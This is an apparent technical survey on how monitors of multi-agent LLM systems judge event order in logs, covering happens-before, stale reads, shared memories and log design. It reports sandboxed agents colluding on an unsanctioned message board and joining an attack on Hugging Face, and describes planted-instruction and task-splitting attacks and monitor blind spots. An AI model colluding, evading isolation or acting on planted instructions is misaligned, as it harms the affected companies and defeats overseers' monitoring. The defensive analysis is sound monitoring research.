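The monitor's table can hold information that the model never receives. In one experiment, Bollig asked Codex with GPT-6 Astra to write a workflow in which the last of four agents reports a coin toss made by the first. The ordinary messages between the agents contained only a meaningless token. All three attempts produced a working condition, because the table carried the result along the chain. A language model in the last agent's place, reading only the ordinary messages, would not have known the result. An event can therefore be visible in CPL's sense even when the decision is not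 exposed to its result.

The monitor and the context can also differ on which report is the latest. If the TestRunner's "failed" arrives before its earlier "passed", the monitor keeps "failed" because that message has the higher count. But if the software appends messages in the order they arrive, the context ends with "passed", and a language model deciding from that text could reach a different conclusion from the monitor.

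### Judging the agent and judging the outcome

The merge case raises separate questions that a single verdict would mix up. The table compares three logs of a Committer that merges without a guard. In each, the pass has already reached the Committer.

| Order of the remaining events | Failure sent before the merge? | Failure visible to the Committer? | Merged version failed a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
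| Failure sent, merge, failure delivered | Yes | No | Yes |
| Merge, failure sent, failure delivered | No | No | Yes |
| Failure sent, failure delivered, merge | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two logs are equivalent because the merge and the sending of the failure report are concurrent. A monitor that goes by send time gives them different verdicts, so its rule is not trace closed. CPL distinguishes only the third log, in which the Committer merged after receiving the failure report. The last column shows whether broken code reached the product, and it is the same for all three logs.

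Send time is useful for evaluating the system, because it helps show whether faster delivery would have stopped the merge. This requires reliable physical clocks, since happens-before doesn't order the send and the merge. But send time is a poor standard for judging the Committer's conduct. Chandy and Misra show that one process can't track every change in a fact that another process controls, because it must be unsure of the fact while the fact is changing. The Committer could obey a rule against merging after any failure, whether or not it had seen the failure, only if it never merged or if the TestRunner agreed not to change its status until the merge was over.

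An acceptable decision by the Committer can also reveal a fault in the workflow. Under Bollig's condition, a pass still counts while further checks are running, which leaves some risk that one of them will fail. A developer could reduce this risk by excluding the status "checking" as well. The Committer would then wait whenever it had seen a further check begin, but it could still merge if that news was also in transit.

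### Possible influence and actual influence

Happens-before records every event that could have affected a later one, whether or not it did. Cheriton and Skeen (1993), in *Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication*, raised this among their objections to message systems that enforce such an order. They thought enforcing it in the network added too much overhead, according to the reading-group notes in MIT CSAIL's *Cheriton and Skeen* (2013). They also argued that applications need ordering rules about their own state, which are "typically stronger than or distinct from" happens-before (quoted in *When is causal broadcast not enough for causal memory*, 2024). Birman, in *A Response to Cheriton and Skeen's Criticism*, defended Isis, one of the systems they criticized, and called their account of causal ordering distorted and incomplete.

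The complaint about overhead matters less to a monitor, which reads the order from a log and doesn't delay any messages. A cautious monitor also needs to track possible influence. If the log includes every channel between the agents, two concurrent events can't have influenced each other, and the monitor can establish this without a replay. In Lamport's counterexample, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who enters another request on a different computer, and the system has no record of the call. Shared files can also carry influence between agents that the log doesn't show.

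The relation still overstates influence. Suppose A reads the salaries and then sends B the single word "ready". The salary read then counts as happening before everything B does after receiving the message, just as if A had sent the whole file. If every agent in a team reports to an orchestrator after each round and waits for new instructions, everything the agents did before reporting counts as happening before everything they do in the next round. A monitor could then reorder events of different agents within a round but never across rounds. Labels or replays could remove some of these dependences.

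A developer can often state an application's rules as conditions on top of happens-before. Suppose a payment requires a manager's approval. If the two are concurrent, a log may list the approval first even though the paying agent had not received it. A CPL condition that requires the approval to be in the payment's past is false whichever comes first in the log, so the monitor rejects the payment. The rule that a test result must concern the right version can be stated this way too. Happens-before can't settle a dispute between two agents that draw on the same budget without exchanging messages, because their withdrawals are concurrent but the order still matters.

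### When agents speak in a different order

Messages between agents can have a large effect. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents assess each of 5,760 invented loan applications in turn. The agents used the same model but had different roles: consumer advocate, data scientist, regulator and risk manager. Only the order of the roles changed. Each agent read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one made the binding decision.

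| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

In their summary statistics, the maximum for the smallest model is 95.4%, not 97.8%, perhaps because the higher figure includes the recommendations of individual agents. The difference hardly affects the conclusion. With 5,760 applications per order, random variation in an approval rate should be about one percentage point, far less than any of these ranges. All three models date from 2024, and Bajaj and colleagues report no results for later ones.

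The paper argues that larger models make such effects stronger. As evidence, it reports that agents based on large models deferred more to earlier speakers, agreeing with one another more than 99.9% of the time and almost never correcting an earlier error. But the order of speakers affected the overall result less in larger models. The range of approval rates fell from about 60 points for the smallest model to about 22 for the two large ones.

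These experiments are consistent with the rule that concurrent events may swap. When the risk manager speaks first instead of last, it writes without the other agents' opinions, and they write with its opinion in their contexts. The agents' sequences of events therefore differ between the two orders, so the orders are not equivalent and a monitor would treat them as different. The results show that this distinction is sometimes necessary, but not how much of the effect comes from what each agent read, because changing the order also changes which role makes the final decision. The effect of changing that role should be small for the large models, whose agents nearly always agreed.

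Bajaj and colleagues also tested a parallel arrangement, in which the four agents work without seeing one another's answers and a fifth agent, the judge, combines them. They conclude that this removes the instability entirely. It does remove the speaking order, and happens-before leaves the four assessments unordered. But the judge still reads them in some order, and the researchers ran only one parallel condition per model, so they did not test whether a different order would change the judge's decision. ChronosAttack showed that such an order can matter for tool results. A monitor can therefore change the order of the four assessments, but not the order in which they were delivered to the judge.

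## Shared files, memories and undeclared channels

Two agents that exchange no messages can still depend on each other if one writes a file that the other reads. If the log doesn't connect the write to the read, the two are concurrent under happens-before, and a monitor may swap their order.

### Old values in a context

Suppose agent A reads prices.csv, agent B corrects a price in the file, and A then emails the supplier. The email quotes the old price, an error known as a stale read, because the software doesn't update a result already in A's context. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent keeps treating such a value as current until it rereads the file or receives notice of the change. Ordinary programs can make the same mistake, but they usually act on a value within milliseconds, whereas an agent may spend minutes generating text first.

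Treating each write as sending a message and each later read as receiving it solves only part of the problem. If B writes before A reads, the correction reaches A, and happens-before links the two events. If A reads first, no information passes between the two events, so they count as concurrent, but a monitor still can't swap them because A would then read the new price. With shared files, a safe swap must therefore also pass the environment test.

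### A run that matches no serial order

Lyu and colleagues recorded a more complicated case on a live cluster run by Kubernetes, software that manages services across a group of machines. A faulty update had put the wrong software version on several services, and agent A had to find and repair them all. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one service, called geo, with the same version as the original. The run had four main events:

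- a₁: A lists the services and finds three with the faulty version.
- b₁: B reads geo's version, which is still the faulty one.
- b₂: B creates the trial copy with that version.
- a₂: A repairs the three services it found.

Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty version and was due to receive live traffic at the next release. The agents had not written to the same service, so assigning each agent its own items to write would not have prevented the error.

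Database researchers call a run serializable if the agents could have worked one after the other, in some order, with every read returning the same result and the final state being the same. This run is not serializable. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired version. If B had gone first, A would have found the trial copy and repaired it too.

The swap rule gives the same answer. The list (a₁) and the creation of the copy (b₂) are dependent, because a list run after b₂ would include the copy. B's read (b₁) and the repair (a₂) are dependent, because the repair changes the version that B read. The other pairs of events from different agents are independent. Six orders keep each agent's own events in sequence.

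| Equivalent orders | Version on the trial copy |
|---|---|
| a₁b₁b₂a₂ = b₁a₁b₂a₂ = a₁b₁a₂b₂ = b₁a₁a₂b₂ | Faulty |
| a₁a₂b₁b₂ | Correct |
| b₁b₂a₁a₂ | Correct |

These classes follow from the dependent pairs, though Lyu and colleagues do not list them. Neither serial order is in the first class. A monitor that used only messages between the agents would put all six orders in one class, even though the orders lead to different results.

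Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would not have acted differently, because each step was correct given what the agent had read. This is less clear for the end of the run, when A's last check listed the new copy and A judged it to be outside its task. A more careful agent might have inspected the copy.

### Repairing only the affected work

Databases usually prevent such runs in one of two ways. With locking, an agent that reads or writes an item blocks conflicting access by others until it has finished. With optimistic control, an agent runs freely, and the software checks at the end whether anything it read has changed. If so, the agent starts again. Because agents read widely and take a long time to finish, locking causes more waiting and optimistic control causes more repeated work.

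CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, instead uses the model's ability to judge whether a change matters. It gives the agents a fixed order of precedence at launch and then applies three rules:

1. A read returns the value that fits the agent's place in the order, so it leaves out writes by agents that come later.
2. A write takes effect immediately. If an agent that comes later has already changed the same item, the software undoes that change where necessary and applies the writes in the right order.
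3. If a write changes something that a later agent has already read, the software adds a notification to that agent's context. The model decides whether the change affects its work and repairs only the affected part.

Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones. Suppose one agent has to set x to half of y, and another has to set y to half of x. If each were notified of the other's changes, they would keep halving the numbers forever. With a fixed order, the second agent corrects its number once and stops. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, have to wait until every earlier agent has finished.

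In the Kubernetes case, B received a notification when A repaired geo. B then changed the version on the trial copy with a single command, 6.4 seconds after A's repair. Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on this task and nine others, with two agents and ten trials per task.

| Method | Time on the Kubernetes task | Average speed over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | 1 |
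| No coordination | 31.8 s, wrong result | about 1.5 |
| Locking | 53.1 s | 1.04 |
| Optimistic control with restarts | 63.7 s | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | 1.4 |

Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. CoAgent's success rate was within about five percentage points of the rate when the agents ran one after the other. It used 15% more tokens, while restarting used 83% more. The researchers chose pairs of tasks that would conflict, so the results don't show how often agents conflict in ordinary work.

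Lyu and colleagues prove that CoAgent's runs are serializable if the model always responds correctly to a notification, but in 5 of 100 trials it misjudged whether the change mattered. They also define equivalence by the agents' behaviour, not by the text of their contexts. After B's repair, its context still contains the old version number and the notification, which a serial run would not have put there. This makes little difference for a version number, but if B had read a salary that the software later withdrew, the salary would also still be in its context.

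### Locking and snapshot isolation

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives a precise test for decisions made from stale values. Agent i reads an item and later commits its output. The test flags the run if another agent j writes a different value to the item in between:

read timeᵢ < write timeⱼ < write timeᵢ, and value readᵢ ≠ value writtenⱼ

Khan used the test to compare locking with snapshot isolation, which lets agents work without locks but rejects a write if something the agent read has since changed. The table shows the share of sessions the test flagged, out of 100 GPT-4o sessions for each combination.

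| Task | No protection | Locking | Snapshot isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor and a reviewer share a document | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A planner finishes before an executor starts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A support ticket passes through three agents | 33% | 0% | 3% |

Khan designed the first task to produce stale reads and the second to avoid them, so these rates are weak evidence about deployed systems. In the remaining 3%, the second agent read the first version of the ticket and passed its decision along without writing to the shared store. Snapshot isolation checked only writes, so it never compared that version with the newer one. A stricter form that also checks read-only steps would catch these cases.

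Snapshot isolation cost about the same as no protection, although a closer comparison found that it used about 8% more tokens on one task. Locking raised the cost of the ticket task by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the document task, both methods rejected the reviewer's write in every session, so they avoided the stale output partly by losing the reviewer's work. In a further test where agents retried, each rejection added about one generation. This helps explain why restarts added so much to the cost for Lyu and colleagues, whose agents restarted nearly once per trial.

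Khan also looked for stale reads in a public collection of agent runs. The detector could analyze 600 of the 1,242 runs and found no stale reads, mainly because few of those runs had agents reading and writing the same items. A related problem, in which one agent silently overwrites another's update, does occur in deployed software. Khan reproduced an instance reported by users of deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

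A stale read doesn't always affect the decision. For some of the flagged cases, Khan replaced the old value, which was an empty entry, with the newer one and reran the decision. The reviewer's output changed in all 43 cases, and the output of an engineer who resolved support tickets changed in 18 of 33. The editor, which could write its text without the missing entry, changed nothing of substance in 100 cases. A language model judged most of these differences, and the editor's result suggests that it rarely counted random variation in wording as a change.

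### Finding out what an agent read

All these methods need a list of what each agent read, which a tool's name and arguments may not provide. For example, one shell command can search a whole folder. CoAgent therefore doesn't let its working agents use the shell directly. Instead, a separate agent turns each command they need into a tool that declares what it reads and writes.

In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) tries to infer the list from the agents' requests. S-Bus is a server that holds shared items and records which version of each an agent fetches. It rejects an agent's write if any other item the agent fetched has since changed. In a planning task, 590 of 639 writes went through on outdated information when the server didn't enforce this rule, compared with none of 638 when it did.

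The list was far from complete within a single step, where fetches accounted for only 26.1% of the agents' references to shared items. The share ranged from 16% to 49% across ten kinds of programming task. In the other references, an agent mentioned an item without fetching it. Many of these items were probably still in its context, because a related experiment reached 99.8% coverage when it also counted fetches from earlier in the session. A record of the context would cover such items, unlike a record of recent requests. Khan describes the 26.1% as a count within single steps in one place and over whole sessions in another, but only the first description is easy to reconcile with the 99.8%.

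Asking the agents what they used is not reliable either. In another experiment, agents listed the shared items they had used at each step. In the same sample of 400 cases, a language-model judge marked 32% of the claimed uses as false, and a human annotator marked 49%. The two agreed on almost all the clear cases, so much of the gap comes from cases where it was hard to say what counted as use. A monitor that relied on the agents' lists would keep some pairs of events apart unnecessarily, and could miss uses that the agents left out.

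Timestamps don't always show whether a read came before a write. In *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems*, Rodríguez, Castañeda and Piña (2026) prove that a monitor outside the system can't always tell whether one operation finished before another began. A monitor that records one time before each operation starts and another after it ends reports only correct orderings, but misses some. Recording both times during the operation catches every ordering but also produces some false ones.

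Suppose B writes a file between 10.1 and 10.2 seconds, and A reads it between 10.3 and 10.4. Delays around the calls may make the log show the write from 10.0 to 10.35 and the read from 10.25 to 10.5. Because these logged times overlap, the monitor can't determine from them whether A received the new contents. It should not treat the overlap as evidence that the read is independent of the write. If the store returns a version number with every read, as S-Bus does, the monitor can identify which write the read reflects without comparing times.

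### Searching a shared memory

A version number identifies one item, but an agent that searches a shared memory also depends on items it never receives. Suppose the memory holds notes about the supplier and returns the two that best match a query. In A's search, "delivery terms" scores 0.82 and "last year's quote" scores 0.79, so A receives both. If B had first added a note about holiday dates that scored 0.80, A would have received that note instead of the quote and known less about prices, even though B never edited the quote.

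Database researchers call an item that would newly match an earlier query a phantom. The trial copy in the Kubernetes case was one, because A had listed the services before the copy existed. Khan states that S-Bus doesn't track phantoms. A system can avoid them by treating the whole memory as one item, but then every added note conflicts with every search. Locking the full list of services caused a similar problem in the Kubernetes case. A's lock on the list stopped B from creating the copy, while B's lock on geo stopped A from repairing geo, so the software had to restart B.

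For a search that ranks every note exactly, a monitor can apply a narrower test. Let s(q, x) be the score of note x for query q, and let s_k be the lowest score among the k notes returned. Adding x after the search can be swapped with the search if

s(q, x) < s_k

because the search would have returned the same notes either way. This requires the log to include the query and the lowest score, and the monitor needs the same scoring model. If the search returned fewer than k notes because there were no others, any addition changes the result. (The test is derived here from the definition of such a search. It can fail with approximate search, where a new note may change which other notes the software examines.)

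Adding one note to a large memory seldom changes what a search returns. Suppose a search returns five notes from a store of 999. A new note that is equally likely to take any place in the ranking has a 0.5% chance of entering the results. After 100 additions, the chance that at least one of them appears is about 38%. Agents working on the same task tend to write about the same things, so the true figures are probably higher.

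An empty search result can also influence an agent. If A searches for a payment approval, finds none and cancels the order, its decision depends on nobody having added an approval yet. A log that lists only the returned notes can't record that dependence, because the search returned none. Labels on the returned notes also miss any notes that affected the ranking without being returned.

### Agents that were meant to be isolated

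A monitor can also wrongly assume that agents share nothing. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes to evaluate their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

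If these agents had been isolated, a monitor could have safely swapped any two events from different agents. The board made that unsafe for all 719,400 pairs among the 1,200 agents, because what one agent posted could enter the context of any other. The dependence began before the first message. Wijk and colleagues note that the agents could already notice one another's activity on a service they shared.

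Someone who read the logs one at a time could have seen an agent receive a request, but not what had led another agent to write it. The investigators reconstructed events by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced back to the same coordinating agent, in some cases through other agents.

Even the combined record had gaps. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to estimate when each action happened. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and some communication took place outside the main board. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on that board. Finding no chain of messages between two events is therefore weaker evidence that they were independent than it would be if the software controlled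 every channel.

### Agents that act alike without a channel

Similar behaviour alone is not evidence of a channel. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, and they had similar tasks. Such agents may make the same choice because they have the same weights and instructions, even if nothing passes between them.

Suppose a company uses one of two model versions for both of its assistants, and an observer thinks either version equally likely. Version X opens salaries.csv with probability 0.9 and version Y with probability 0.1. To the observer, each assistant has a 50% chance of opening the file. If their choices were unrelated, both would open it 25% of the time. The actual figure is

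½ · (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.41

The two assistants' choices are correlated because they have a common cause. Once the observer knows that the version is X, the probability that both open the file is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and learning what one assistant did gives no further information about the other. The product is the same in either order, so a monitor can swap the two reads, but it should not count the second assistant's behaviour as independent confirmation of what it learned from the first.

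Someone can separate the two explanations by replaying the run with the first assistant's action changed and checking whether the second assistant's probabilities change. In the Hugging Face case, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during one part of the attack quickly joined in. They learned about the attack from the board, but their shared training may explain why they responded in the same way. The investigators studied only agents that had used the board, so they couldn't compare them with similar agents that hadn't.

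A common cause can also arise during a run, for example when both assistants read a notice that a manager has just posted. The monitor can then leave the two reactions unordered, but it must place both after the notice.

### Requests that share a server

Two agents can also affect each other slightly by using the same model server at the same time. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order can change the result because computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

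Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent a Qwen3 model the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued one way and 8 another, and more differences followed. When the researchers used calculations that gave the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

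By a strict definition, each of these answers depended on how busy the server was, and therefore on requests from strangers. But batch size depends on how many requests arrive together, not on their content, so it is very unlikely to carry a salary from one agent to another. It matters more for replays, where a small rounding difference can change the choice between two nearly equal options. The unchanged replays that serve as a control should therefore run on an equally busy server.

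## Choosing a dependence relation for a monitor

A monitor has to keep the dependences that bear on its verdict and ignore the rest. If it counted every effect as a dependence, even a rounding error changed by an unrelated user's request, it could never swap two events that used the same server. The table compares five relations. A monitor would apply traced use, measured influence or exposure in addition to the environment test.

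| Relation | What it needs | Cost | Wrongly independent | Wrongly dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment independence | What each call read and changed | One check per pair of calls | Anything that passes through a context | Changes that nobody cares about, such as access times |
| Traced use | The text of results and later outputs | Text matching, or a model call per action | Steered choices, actions that never happened | Coincidental matches, shared topics |
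| Measured influence | Exact contexts and a model to rerun | Up to hundreds of model calls per pair | Small effects, results that duplicate each other | Random variation between replays |
| Exposure | What each context held at each decision | Bookkeeping | Order effects within a turn, unlogged channels | Every harmless result |
| Total order | A position number for each event | None | Nothing, if the recorded order is right | Every accident of timing |

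These relations don't form a single scale from loose to strict. Traced use can link a message to a file that happens to contain the same number, even if replays would show no influence. Exposure, however, includes every influence that reaches a decision through its context.

### Two kinds of mistake

Under environment independence, a monitor that enforces the company's rule about salaries.csv must give all six orders of the supplier report the same verdict, so it will be wrong about three of them, however good its judgement. Treating dependent events as independent removes the evidence of what the assistant knew when it wrote the message.

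Treating independent events as dependent doesn't force any wrong verdicts. Under total order, each log is in its own class, so a perfect monitor could still judge all six correctly. But an imperfect monitor may give different verdicts to logs that differ only because one disk was faster. Similarly, the models that Bounite and Iklassov tested changed their decisions when they received the same file in a different order. A monitor could reduce this variation by sorting independent events into a standard order or voting over several orders, but not where its relation treats those events as dependent.

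If a monitor sorts a log and stores only the sorted version, it may erase evidence that later analysis can't recover. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, warns of the same problem when an analysis discards a decisive part of a long log early on. The monitor should keep the recorded order and apply its dependence relation when it reads the log, so that somebody can apply a stricter relation later.

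### The case for exposure as the default

A monitor can read exposure from a good log, without replays or guesses about what the model found important, but it always has to infer influence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* makes a related distinction between records that the agent's software produces directly and relations inferred afterwards.

Inferred relations are also open to disagreement. According to the survey, one run can have several defensible dependency graphs, for example because annotators disagree about whether to count a passage that was present but unnecessary. One option it discusses is scoring against a minimal graph, which keeps only the links needed to explain the outputs. But this would discard cases where either of two results is enough on its own. If the assistant had read both salaries.csv and its backup copy, a minimal graph would keep only one of the two reads, and the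 monitor might then move the other past the message.

The main objection to exposure is that it orders nearly all events when an agent has a single growing context. This matters less than it seems to, because when an agent makes one call at a time and waits for each result, the model chooses the order of the calls, so little of that order is accidental. Arbitrary order comes mostly from parallel calls, background tools and separate agents, and exposure does leave events unordered in those cases.

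A more serious objection is that, under exposure, having a file in the context is itself a reason for suspicion. An assistant that opened the salary file for a legitimate reason early in a long run would have it in its context for every later message. If the monitor raised an alarm for each of those messages, its users would soon ignore them.

Measured influence is useful as additional evidence. The monitor can keep its record that the salary read came before the message and attach the outcome of a replay test, such as "the message came out the same in 299 replays without the file". A reviewer can then give the alarm a low priority. The order stays in the log in case the test missed something, perhaps because another result contained the same salary. If the message contains a figure copied from the file, the monitor can attach that too, and the reviewer can give the alarm a high priority.

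### When to loosen or tighten the relation

The case for a looser relation is strongest when the log is long and contains many harmless reads. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) presents about 6,200 transcripts for testing monitors and a formula for a monitor's cost. If a monitor rereads the whole log so far at every step, the amount of text it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

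Suppose a log has 200 steps of 500 tokens each. Reading it once takes 100,000 tokens, while rereading it at every step takes about 10 million. If 160 of the steps are reads of public files that can swap with everything else, the monitor can move them to the end and read them once. It then needs 410,000 tokens for the other 40 steps and 80,000 for the reads, about 5% of the original total. (Pramod and colleagues note that the difference in practice is usually smaller than the worst case.)

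Full exposure would not permit reordering the public reads, because each public file was in the context for every later decision. A monitor that looks only for leaks can use a narrower relation, called confidential exposure. This relation preserves the order between the delivery of confidential data to an agent and anything that agent writes or sends, but lets public reads be reordered freely. It needs reliable labels but no replays. It would be unsuitable for a monitor that also looks for planted instructions, because those can be in a public file.

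Order effects within a turn are the best reason for a stricter dependence relation. Exposure, as defined so far, treats results that arrive together as an unordered set, since the model reads all of them before its next decision. But ChronosAttack showed that their order alone can reverse a model's choice. A monitor that treated the two orders as equivalent would lose the only sign that someone had manipulated the choice by delaying a result.

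To catch the effects of delivery order, the monitor should treat two deliveries to the same context as dependent whenever a decision follows them. It can still ignore the order in which the tools ran and returned. If the software always sorts results before delivery, the stricter rule adds no overhead, because the order of the results in the text no longer depends on timing.

### Matching the relation to the question

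A monitor meant to assess damage needs mainly the environment test. If the supplier received a salary, the damage is the same whether or not the assistant had a good reason to read the file. Some questions require even less information about order. Pramod and colleagues describe an attack in which an orchestrating agent splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests and sends each to a different sub-agent. The harm is visible only when the sub-agents' logs are combined, so a monitor needs all the requests, but not their order, to detect it.

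To investigate a possible leak, the monitor must determine which agents had the confidential data when they wrote something. This requires confidential exposure within each agent and the happens-before relation between agents. Traced use can confirm a leak but can't rule one out, because an agent may reword what it read.

Questions about intent need the most detail. Suppose an assistant reads an email that contains a planted instruction and then sends salary data to an outsider. The assistant may have been following the instruction. If the monitor reorders these actions so that the assistant reads the email after sending the data, the assistant appears to have leaked the data on its own initiative. As Pramod and colleagues point out, an agent can't act on a planted instruction before reading it, so the original order is evidence about where the idea to send the data came from.

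Replays can add to that evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* separates results that caused a step from results that changed how the agent carried it out. To judge intent, the monitor mostly has to determine whether the assistant would have sent any message without the email, whereas a leak investigation is often about what the message contained. The assistant's stated reasons are weaker evidence. The survey classes them as declarations, since a model can cite a passage it didn't use or act on one it never mentions.

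Developers can settle such choices before a run. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes iCORE, a system that records which agent was responsible for each piece of work and what evidence supported it. The developer declares in advance which differences between records don't matter. These may include differences in newly generated identifiers and unimportant timestamps, but not in who had each task, its status, what it covered or the evidence for the final result. Two records that count as equivalent must remain so after any permitted update.

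Whether a monitor can ignore the order of two events in an agent's log depends on the question it is used to answer. Suppose an agent reads prices.csv and salaries.csv before sending a message. When checking for leaks, the monitor can treat the two reads as interchangeable because both came before the message. But if prices.csv contained an instruction to open salaries.csv, the order of the reads matters for judging the agent's intent.

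A monitor used to answer several questions can permit only the swaps that are safe for all of them, or it can apply a separate relation for each question. Separate relations let it ignore more of the log's order for each question, but it must then analyse the log several times.

### Swaps in one direction

Some swaps are safe in only one direction. *On the Complexity of Checking Soundness of Natural Reductions* (Enea, Farzan and Klumpp, 2026) uses such swaps to verify concurrent programs. Semi-commutativity lets x followed by y become y followed by x if the new order allows every behaviour that the old one did, and perhaps more. If the new order is safe, so is the old one, but the reverse may not hold.

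A monitor can apply the same idea to suspicion. (This use is derived here from their definition, and is not an established method for agent logs.) In the supplier report, let b be the read of salaries.csv and c the message to an outsider. A monitor that looks for leaks may make the swap

u c b v → u b c v

This swap adds the salaries to the context in which the model wrote the message. Assuming that sending the message returned no confidential data, the swap removes no such data from any other context, so it can only add suspicion of a leak. The reverse swap could remove suspicion, so the monitor must not make it. If u b c v passes the check, u c b v does too, but if u b c v fails, that shows only that there would have been a problem if the read had come first.

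In the order cab, the assistant sends the message (c), then reads the prices (a), then reads the salary data (b). Swapping the two reads gives cba, and then moving the salary read before the message gives bca. The company's rule accepts cab but rejects bca, so a monitor that reported the result for bca as a finding about cab would raise a false alarm.

One-way swaps are most useful when the log leaves the order uncertain. Suppose the salary read ran in the background, and the log shows when the file system returned the data but not when the software delivered it to the context. The monitor can assume the earliest possible delivery. If the message went to the company's payroll provider, which is allowed to see salaries, the log passes even on that assumption. If it went to the supplier, a leak was possible, and the monitor has to look for more evidence.

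Enea and colleagues never reorder actions within a thread, and a thread corresponds to a single agent's context. Within one agent, the rearranged log therefore shows the most the agent could have known, and the agent might never have produced that log.

The safe direction depends on what the monitor suspects.

| Events | Suspicion | Move that can only add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential read, outside message | The message leaked data | Read earlier |
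| Approval, payment | Nobody had authorised the payment | Approval later |
| Planted instruction, harmful call | The agent acted on its own initiative | Instruction later |

An event can belong in two rows. If a memo contains both the salaries and permission to share them, moving it earlier makes a leak more likely but makes it less likely that permission is missing. No order is the worst case for both questions, so the monitor has to check each separately.

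For one finished log and one question about leaks, the monitor can easily find the worst case by moving each delivery of confidential data as early as its other dependences allow. It is harder to prove in advance that checking certain orders will cover every future log. Enea and colleagues study this problem for programs in which any number of threads run the same code. For the kinds of restricted order they consider, a computer can check coverage in polynomial time if the threads don't synchronise. With locks, the problem is coNP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases probably doesn't exist. A developer whose agents lock shared files could face this harder version.

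### What the log must hold

A monitor can apply these relations only if the log contains the necessary facts. Two recent surveys show how well current logs cover these facts. Wang and colleagues compare 16 approaches to agent logging on ten criteria, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* lists the fields that future systems should record.

| The log must hold | Criteria in the log survey | Fields in the provenance survey |
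|---|---|---|
| The exact context, or an identifier for its version, at each decision | Partly: prompts count as inputs, but so do tool arguments | Partly: which items the software supplied to each step |
| Separate events for sending a message and delivering it | Messages, with no separate delivery event | Sender, receiver and content, with no separate delivery event |
| Summaries of the context and deletions from it | None specifically | Sources of derived text; deletions from long-term memory |
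| Shared reads, with the version returned | None specifically | Queries, returned items, ranking scores and earlier versions |

The name of one of the ten criteria, "execution context", could mislead a developer. It refers to the identities, relations and changing states of the agents, so a log can meet it without containing the text that the model received. A log can also meet the criterion for inputs and results by recording a tool's arguments and output, but that doesn't show whether the result was still in the context fifty decisions later.

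Wang and colleagues also find that logs capture events inside one agent more consistently than interactions between agents. To capture an interaction, a log must preserve which agents took part and how the events are related, as well as what happened at both ends. For a message, an identifier shared by the sending and delivery events would do this.

Storing the full context at every decision takes a lot of space. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and adds 500 tokens after each of its first 99 decisions. Copying the context at all 100 decisions stores about 3.5 million tokens, although the distinct text is under 60,000 tokens. The software can instead store each piece once and record, for each decision, an ordered list of the pieces in the context. A deleted piece is then missing from the next list. A summary appears as a new piece, and the log should also record which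 pieces the summarising model read.

The ordered list also records the sequence of results within a turn, which a plain list of supplied items leaves out. For shared stores, the log must include the version of each item returned. For a search, it must also include the query, the lowest score and any empty result. The log should mark which calls came from the same model response and include decisions that led to no action, such as a final answer.

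Such a log is a risk because it contains a copy of the salaries. A monitor that checks only exposure can use labels and identifiers while the text stays in restricted storage, but replays need the text. Somebody could also alter the log. None of the systems compared in *From Agent Traces to Trust* is reported to protect its records against later changes, so a monitor depends on the honesty of whoever holds them. That person could make any swap, including one that the relation forbids.

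Wang and colleagues suggest withholding one type of record at a time to find out which types an analysis needs. A developer could do this with logs whose correct verdicts are known, removing first the delivery events and then the deletions, to see which verdicts change.

### A joint log of several agents

Pramod and colleagues give a rule for combining the logs of several agents when one organisation controls them all. The monitor merges the logs in time order, and each internal message appears twice, once as sent and once as received. If the organisation controls only some of the agents, the monitor sees only the other agents' messages to and from the agents it can observe.

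Recording each message twice fits the requirement for separate events and prevents the false links that arise when one event stands for the whole message. It also lets the monitor compute happens-before if it can match the two entries. But the rule doesn't distinguish a message's arrival from its delivery to the context. It also doesn't account for a context that the software has shortened, because the underlying model assumes the agent can read its entire history.

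Merging by time puts concurrent events in an arbitrary order, so the monitor should use the merged log as a display and take the permitted swaps from happens-before. Shared files and memories need their own entries. (The hidden message board in the Hugging Face incident is a reminder that the list of channels may be incomplete.)

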